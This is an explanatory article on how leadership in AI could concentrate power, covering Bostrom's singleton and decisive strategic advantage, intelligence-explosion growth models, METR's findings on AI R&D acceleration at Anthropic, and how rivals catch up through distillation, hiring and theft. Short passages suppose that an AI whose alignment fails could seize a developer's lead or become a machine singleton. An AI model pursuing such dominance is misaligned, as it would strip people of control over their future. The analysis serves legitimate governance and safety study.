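# How AI dominance could concentrate power, and when a singleton could form

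## What a singleton is, and what counts as a decisive advantage

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can stop anyone from displacing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) to help people think about humanity's long-term future. He borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted it because some of them expect that a company, a government or an AI system that gets far enough ahead in AI could become such an agency. Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, leaving many independent powers.

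### Bostrom's definition

The agency at the top needs two powers. First, it must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. A planetary government that collected taxes everywhere but could fall to a coup would lack this power. Second, it must exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom gives taxation and the allocation of territory as examples. A state that nobody could invade, but whose orders stopped at its own border, would lack this control over the rest of the world.

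The domain need not be the Earth. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach, because there would then be more than one agency at the top level, and the outsiders might threaten it.

Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity was strong enough to endanger the machine or thwart its plans. He also includes the "transcending upload", a human mind that is copied into a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world.

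Two further cases have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values and everyone who holds them as a single agency in a broad sense. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code spreads. Its followers must give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who complies, outsiders do worse than followers, so self-interest leads them to join too. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate world society's actions, the result is a singleton formed without conquest or a central government.

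Bostrom treats a world government in the ordinary sense as only one type of singleton. A singleton could contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by voting. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton might destroy the civilisation it came from as soon as it took power.

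In Bostrom's account, all these kinds of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such problems, an arms race for example, everyone would gain if all held back, but each party has reason to press on. A singleton would have this ability whether it was cruel or kind.

Later writers often use the word more narrowly. *What is an AI singleton?*, a question-and-answer page from the textbook AI Safety Book, describes an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. This definition leaves out the republic and the dictatorship, and it makes permanence part of the meaning, whereas Bostrom wrote only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable. The difference matters because an agency could reach supremacy and later lose it, for instance if its security technology decayed.

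### The vocabulary of AI

Bostrom's 2005 note treats AI as one of several routes to a singleton. Another is molecular nanotechnology, the construction of things at the scale of molecules. Bostrom writes that a breakthrough in either field might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could then use to keep others from catching up. The more recent literature focuses on AI and uses its own terms.

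Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, but definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a much lower standard, requiring only that a system reliably plan and carry out complex tasks across different domains. Two authors can therefore agree about what AI systems can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

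Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. In US government papers, however, the term may now refer to any kind of AI, including an ordinary chatbot. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies are now supposed to use the new term, though some still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

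An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research and engineering faster. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Rendall and colleagues point out that the loop could work by improving software, the quality of AI chips, or the ability to manufacture those chips at scale. They think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

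Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what those responsible for it intend. Without alignment, a developer could own the world's most powerful system but be unable to control it. In business, a moat is a barrier that keeps rivals from catching up with a leader. A secret training method or a stock of chips that nobody else can buy could be a moat.

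### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A holder could have this advantage without using it, so Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading guide to the relevant chapter, asks separately whether an AI project will attain it and whether the project will then use it to make a singleton.

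*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain such an advantage, counts it as decisive only if the actor also has a plausible political will to use it. The actor must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. By this test, a disease that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, because the group might accept those deaths and the democracy would not. The test is suited to forecasting what a particular actor will do next. For most other purposes, Bostrom's version, which requires only the ability, seems safer because an actor's reluctance may not last. For example, a government that would never strike may lose office to one that would.

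The closest historical case to a decisive advantage is probably the start of the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that several senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It is also doubtful that the advantage was decisive. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader suggested that a quick attack with the first few bombs, followed by rapid production of more, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would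 not have crippled it.

Dominating the world takes much more than the power to destroy it. Several states can devastate the world with nuclear weapons today, but none of them can rule it. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could break. It adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter condition, requiring the holder to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. That seems very hard to verify in advance.

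The "other resources" in the definition deserve as much attention as the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls a similar position a "strategic monopoly" on power, suggests that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spaniards won with more than steel and gunpowder. Readers of Grace's guide who argued over the same example pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried, the leaders they took hostage, and the many local rebels who joined them. The advantage also need not be military. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes any national race for such an advantage, raises the possibility that a state could gain it through propaganda and mass persuasion, or by economic means. A *decisive economic advantage*, meaning a purely economic lead that keeps widening, is different,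 because a leader could outgrow all its rivals without being able to subdue any of them.

High capability is not in itself a decisive advantage either. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies can together do far more than all of humanity. If thousands of firms and governments each control some of the copies, no single party controls their combined capability. She thinks control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way.

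### Five positions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI and power slide between several kinds of dominance, some commercial and some political.

| Position | What the holder has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market leadership | The largest share of a market in which competitors still sell | Nvidia in AI chips |
| Monopoly | Sole control of the supply of some product | TSMC, very nearly, in the most advanced chips |
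| Hegemony | More power than any other state and the largest say in the rules, among states that can still refuse | The United States in the 1990s |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The means to dominate the whole world, used or unused | A state that could disarm all its rivals at once but leaves them alone |
| Singleton | Supremacy over the whole domain, with the power to prevent any threat to it | A democratic world republic with no independent power within reach |

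Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Yet neither company has an army, and governments can tax both companies, regulate them or restrict their exports.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* conflates commercial and political dominance. Under the heading "The Singleton Fallacy", it attacks the belief that one company would build AGI, control it through scale and an early start, and sell access to the rest of the world. That belief concerns a monopoly, and it may well be wrong. But a company that supplied AGI to every customer on Earth would still not be a singleton if a court could break it up or a state could seize its data centres. Evidence that the AI model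 market is competitive also does not settle whether some state could one day gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Hegemony is closer to a singleton, but other powers can still refuse a hegemon's demands. In the 1990s the United States had no equal, but Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that could have destroyed it, and China governed itself as it chose. Scholars of international relations call a world without any authority above the states "anarchy", and it persists under a hegemon. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", as Rendall and colleagues put it.

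### From a lead to lasting control

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into three camps. Members of one of them, the "dominance doctrine", hold that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. In their scenario the leader automates AI research, so that its lead feeds on itself. It then uses the AI to develop weapons that can neutralise its opponents cheaply, and keeps an unassailable world order afterwards. The story contains at least five separate claims:

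1. A lead appears. One actor gets clearly ahead of its nearest rival in AI.
2. The lead grows faster than rivals can close it.
3. Barriers protect it from imitation, theft and competing investment.
4. The holder turns it into control over others.
5. That control lasts.

Each link can fail on its own. Several developers might advance side by side, with no clear lead. A real lead might stay the same size or shrink, which would make it a *first-mover advantage*, an early start that fades. Or it might grow, then gradually disappear as rivals copied the leader's methods. A leader that kept rivals from catching up could become immensely rich and still face states with nuclear weapons, or be unwilling to use force. A conqueror could later lose control to a revolt or an internal split.

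Other authors separate the later links similarly. Stead and Hobbs say that extreme concentration of power requires that an actor acquire power through AI and use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the new order become entrenched. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts it must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. However, the chain does not cover every way a singleton could form. Bostrom's converging values and self-enforcing moral code need no leader, so the first four links do not apply to them.

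A person, a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system could hold the lead. Bostrom mentions a single state, an elite group or an individual. Amadori and colleagues report that some members of the dominance camp hope for a coalition of democracies that would use its lead to press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds the leaders of an international AI project, if a treaty punished defecting countries severely enough.

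The holder can also change. A small team might do the research while a much larger body controls it, a distinction Grace takes from Bostrom's book. A government that foresaw an intelligence explosion might take over the company about to start one. If alignment fails, the lead could pass to the AI itself, which would then have overtaken even the state or company that built it.

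## How a small lead in AI research could grow

A company a few months ahead in AI today has models only slightly better than its rivals'. The argument that such a lead could become enormous depends on an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's models write code, design experiments and generate training data for their successors. A rival can go through the same cycle, but it starts later, and in the meantime its models are worse at AI research.

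### Bostrom's growth formula

Bostrom described the speed of such a process with one equation in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of Grace's reading guide, gives it in words:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, whether from human researchers or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

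Suppose that intelligence is a single number, I, and that recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) stays constant at k. While a fixed team of people does all the work, I rises at a constant rate. Once the system does the work itself, effort is proportional to I, so dI/dt = I/k and I grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance also falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels the increase in effort, and I rises at a constant rate again, however good the system becomes at research. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore about how fast recalcitrance rises compared with effort.

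*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, points out that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only". One of his curves runs to infinity after 18 months, but he adds that recalcitrance would stop being constant as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

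Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years). A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found the case for this weak. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance, meaning little resistance to improvement, partly because a new system could immediately exploit existing stocks of hardware and written material. The commenter replied that AI developers seemed to have used these up already, and that each could give only one boost anyway. If so, the case for a fast or moderate transition depends almost entirely on a huge increase in optimisation power.

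### What six months is worth at different speeds

If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the other project. If capability doubles every two months, the gap contains three doublings and the leader is 8 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the gap contains six doublings and the leader is 64 times as capable.

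The gap widens because the leader enters the fast phase first. Suppose the leader's AI is at level 2 and the follower's is at level 1, and both have been doubling every six months. At level 2 the AI becomes good enough to take over the research, and the leader starts to double every month. Six months later the leader is at 128, while the follower has only just reached 2. From then on both double monthly, so the leader stays 64 times ahead, although its lead in calendar time is still six months.

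This assumes that the follower reaches each level exactly six months after the leader, which requires similar compute and equally good ideas. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Copying the leader's methods, hiring its staff or stealing its work would shorten the delay, and a shortage of chips would lengthen it.

The fast phase also has to last for the leader to stay ahead. If progress stopped at 128, the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would have been far ahead for most of a year, which might or might not be long enough to do anything irreversible. No accepted scale gives "64 times as capable" a definite meaning, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism, not the size of any real lead.

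### When software alone could accelerate progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that better software might be enough to make the doubling time fall quickly, even though chip factories take years to build. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their analysis by the research organisation Forethought, defines a software intelligence explosion as runaway progress from better algorithms, training methods and data on existing hardware.

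If AI could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system, a company with such AI could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. That alone would make progress much faster than it is now. Progress might not keep accelerating, though, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work.

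One number captures the condition. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the effort available each month. The next doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the previous one:

- If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Starting from six months, the next ones take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months.
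- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.
- If r is 0.5, the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months. Progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Progress accelerates without new hardware if r is above 1. To judge whether it is, Eth and Davidson compared the recent rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1 in their model.

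This evidence is suggestive but limited. A count of researchers leaves out the growing stock of chips they used to run experiments. If the added chips account for much of the past progress, the returns to research labour alone are lower than the comparison implies. The follow-up paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the process in more detail, but both papers rely heavily on the same estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their agreement adds little independent support.

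The main objection is that limited compute would slow research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Training each new generation of models can also take months, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson accept that both obstacles would slow progress, but they reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the same chips could run more experiments and finish each training run sooner. Their reply holds if the results of small experiments carry over to large models. Some methods may work only at a scale that nobody has yet tried, and more efficient small experiments would not find them.

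### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether such a loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the study. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

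METR's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

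The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a reader who saw only the released models could have argued for a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace.

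Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives the same caveat about an earlier speed-up. That speed-up seems to have coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It shows that a new technique can speed up progress without a self-reinforcing loop. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it probably already includes much of that earlier speed-up.

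METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the *current* acceleration, while other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check this guess because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

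Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the documentation concerns a single model.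 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### How much work AI is doing, and how much the chips are doing

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that if only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the measurements are uncertain. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times with labour alone takes 4 to 9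 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current figure at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

This calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but that does not rule out faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise 5.3 times if research compute stays the same, but only 3 times if research compute doubles. After allowing for this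 kind of increase in research compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, the loop depends on added compute more than it appears to, and a leader would have to keep finding more chips to sustain the same rate of progress.

Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 analysis, has since revised his view. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he breaks the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he had thought, and the third a bit stronger. He has changed his view only slightly on the second, where compute could be a bottleneck. Anthropic's speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not test the more moderate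 view, which he finds more plausible, that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, have shifted their views further. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all predict that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's report, so they are not independent evidence of the acceleration. Several also extrapolate from a trend that is only about a year old.

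### How far apart the leaders are

In June 2026, Cotra described the top AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as having stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, and called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) she argues that this may not last. If AI greatly accelerates research, a lead of the same number of months becomes a much larger lead in capability. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Everyone else might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against it.

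The acceleration measured so far is much too small for that. At twice the old pace, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, which is useful to a business but hardly overwhelming. At ten times the old pace, it would equal two and a half years. Cotra's argument therefore depends on acceleration continuing well past what METR found, and she says the details depend heavily on how fast the transition is.

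METR's study covers only Anthropic. If its rivals are speeding up equally, the gap between them stays constant in months but grows in capability. If they are speeding up less, the gap grows in months as well. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening, because each company has unreleased models more powerful than the ones it sells. A company could pull far ahead internally while its public products still looked much like everyone else's. To address this, Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. She is more doubtful about trying to keep several companies at the same level. That would be difficult to engineer, and a closer race would leave each company less time for alignment work.

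### Christiano and Hanson

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case against a sudden jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, the world would already be full of capable AI when the most powerful systems arrived, so a project could not leap from obscurity to dominance. In 2022 he added that AI's ability to improve itself will grow gradually, without a crucial threshold. Events so far fit this view quite well. AI's share of the research has grown over several model generations, and several companies have stayed near the front.

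But continuous progress can still be very fast. Even in Christiano's "slow" scenario, the economy doubles in four years, compared with around two decades now. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper estimate that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that these AI workers might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Both projects in the earlier example also progress without jumps, yet one ends up 64 times ahead. Christiano's argument makes a surprise from an unknown project unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about a company that is already ahead.

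In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many different teams. He said that no single project can outgrow the rest of the world because each team depends on what the others produce. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, he still thought it very unlikely that one system would suddenly leap ahead.

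METR's findings count against Hanson's argument without refuting it. They suggest that one company has roughly doubled its own pace, mostly by using its own AI. The underlying advances may well be small and numerous, as Hanson would expect, but a company with enough AI researchers could make many of them without outside help. It would still need chips and benefit from ideas that others published. Hanson's argument also requires small innovations to spread between teams, and Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep some of them from spreading.

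## How rivals catch up by copying, hiring and stealing

Most of a developer's lead in AI is knowledge, including which methods work, which data to use, and the trained model. Rivals can get this knowledge by reading the leader's papers, working out its methods independently, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers, or obtaining the models. How long a lead lasts depends on how much and how soon rivals gain in each of these ways.

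### Papers, rediscovery and new staff

Rivals can learn a new method for free from a published paper. Jared Grogan notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with efficiency techniques that US developers also knew. V3 saves a great deal of compute by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at each step. But papers usually leave out the failed experiments and the data. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it was published would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes takes about three months.

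Even if the leader keeps its method secret, its product shows rivals what is possible, and they can work hard to rediscover how to do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own, some trained with several times less compute.

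Researchers who change employer bring knowledge of what did *not* work, which papers leave out. This is valuable because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. The new employer still needs months to turn that knowledge into a model, because it doesn't get the old employer's code, data or chips. Staff also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. It doubts that copying and hiring can make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' compute, and some followers have even less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

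### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets behaviour that the leader may have needed years of research to produce. Distillation doesn't need very much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

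A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but poorly elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model generally needs large-scale training by trial and error, so the follower still needs its own training system. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

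On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used a grey market of proxies to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They advise American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, so that the data is less useful.

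One allegation shows how fast this channel can be. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than six weeks to collect and use the data.

Parts of the advisory are careless, though. It dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek supposedly used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. None of the Claude models on that list existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download for free.

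China rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

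Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated. According to Reuters, China hopes that distillation will help offset American limits on its access to chips. The US agencies put distillation at the centre of Chinese progress, whereas China's foreign ministry credits the country's own efforts. Epoch AI's estimate fits neither view well, since a several-fold saving is substantial but would not close a tenfold gap in compute. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, also credits Chinese companies with strong researchers and good base models, and argues that distillation mainly shortens the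 expensive last step to a near-frontier model.

### Released and stolen weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single hard drive. But the weights don't include the training data or the experience needed to build a successor, and running many copies takes a lot of chips.

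Rivals can use an open-weight model as soon as they have downloaded it. The idea that such models would wipe out any lead became popular in May 2023, when someone leaked a memo by a Google researcher arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. Hobbyists had been rapidly improving LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 renewed interest in the idea. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", but thinks the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

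The leaders rarely give away their best work. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two days before GPT-5, which scored 150. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese followers, so these models spread capabilities to the leader as well as to its other rivals. Followers can also stop sharing, and Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

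Unlike copying or hiring, theft could give a rival the leader's current best model, including one that nobody outside the company has used. Copying the files might take hours, but getting access to them could take months or years of hacking or recruiting insiders. Public evidence on model theft is limited. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files would help a rival build better hardware, but it would still have to train its own model.

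### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI does this for its Capabilities Index and for narrower tests, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. It also compares countries in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. Two government bodies have also made estimates: Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

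| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, since January 2026 (published in May) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | UK AISI |
| The same, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
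| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

Most estimates of the lag therefore fall between three and eight months. The comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The longer figure is probably a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

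A lag in months doesn't measure how far ahead the best model is today. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The gap in ability can be especially large after a sudden advance. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

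### Lags in earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compiled a table of when different countries achieved strategically important technologies. These are some of the races between the first two:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
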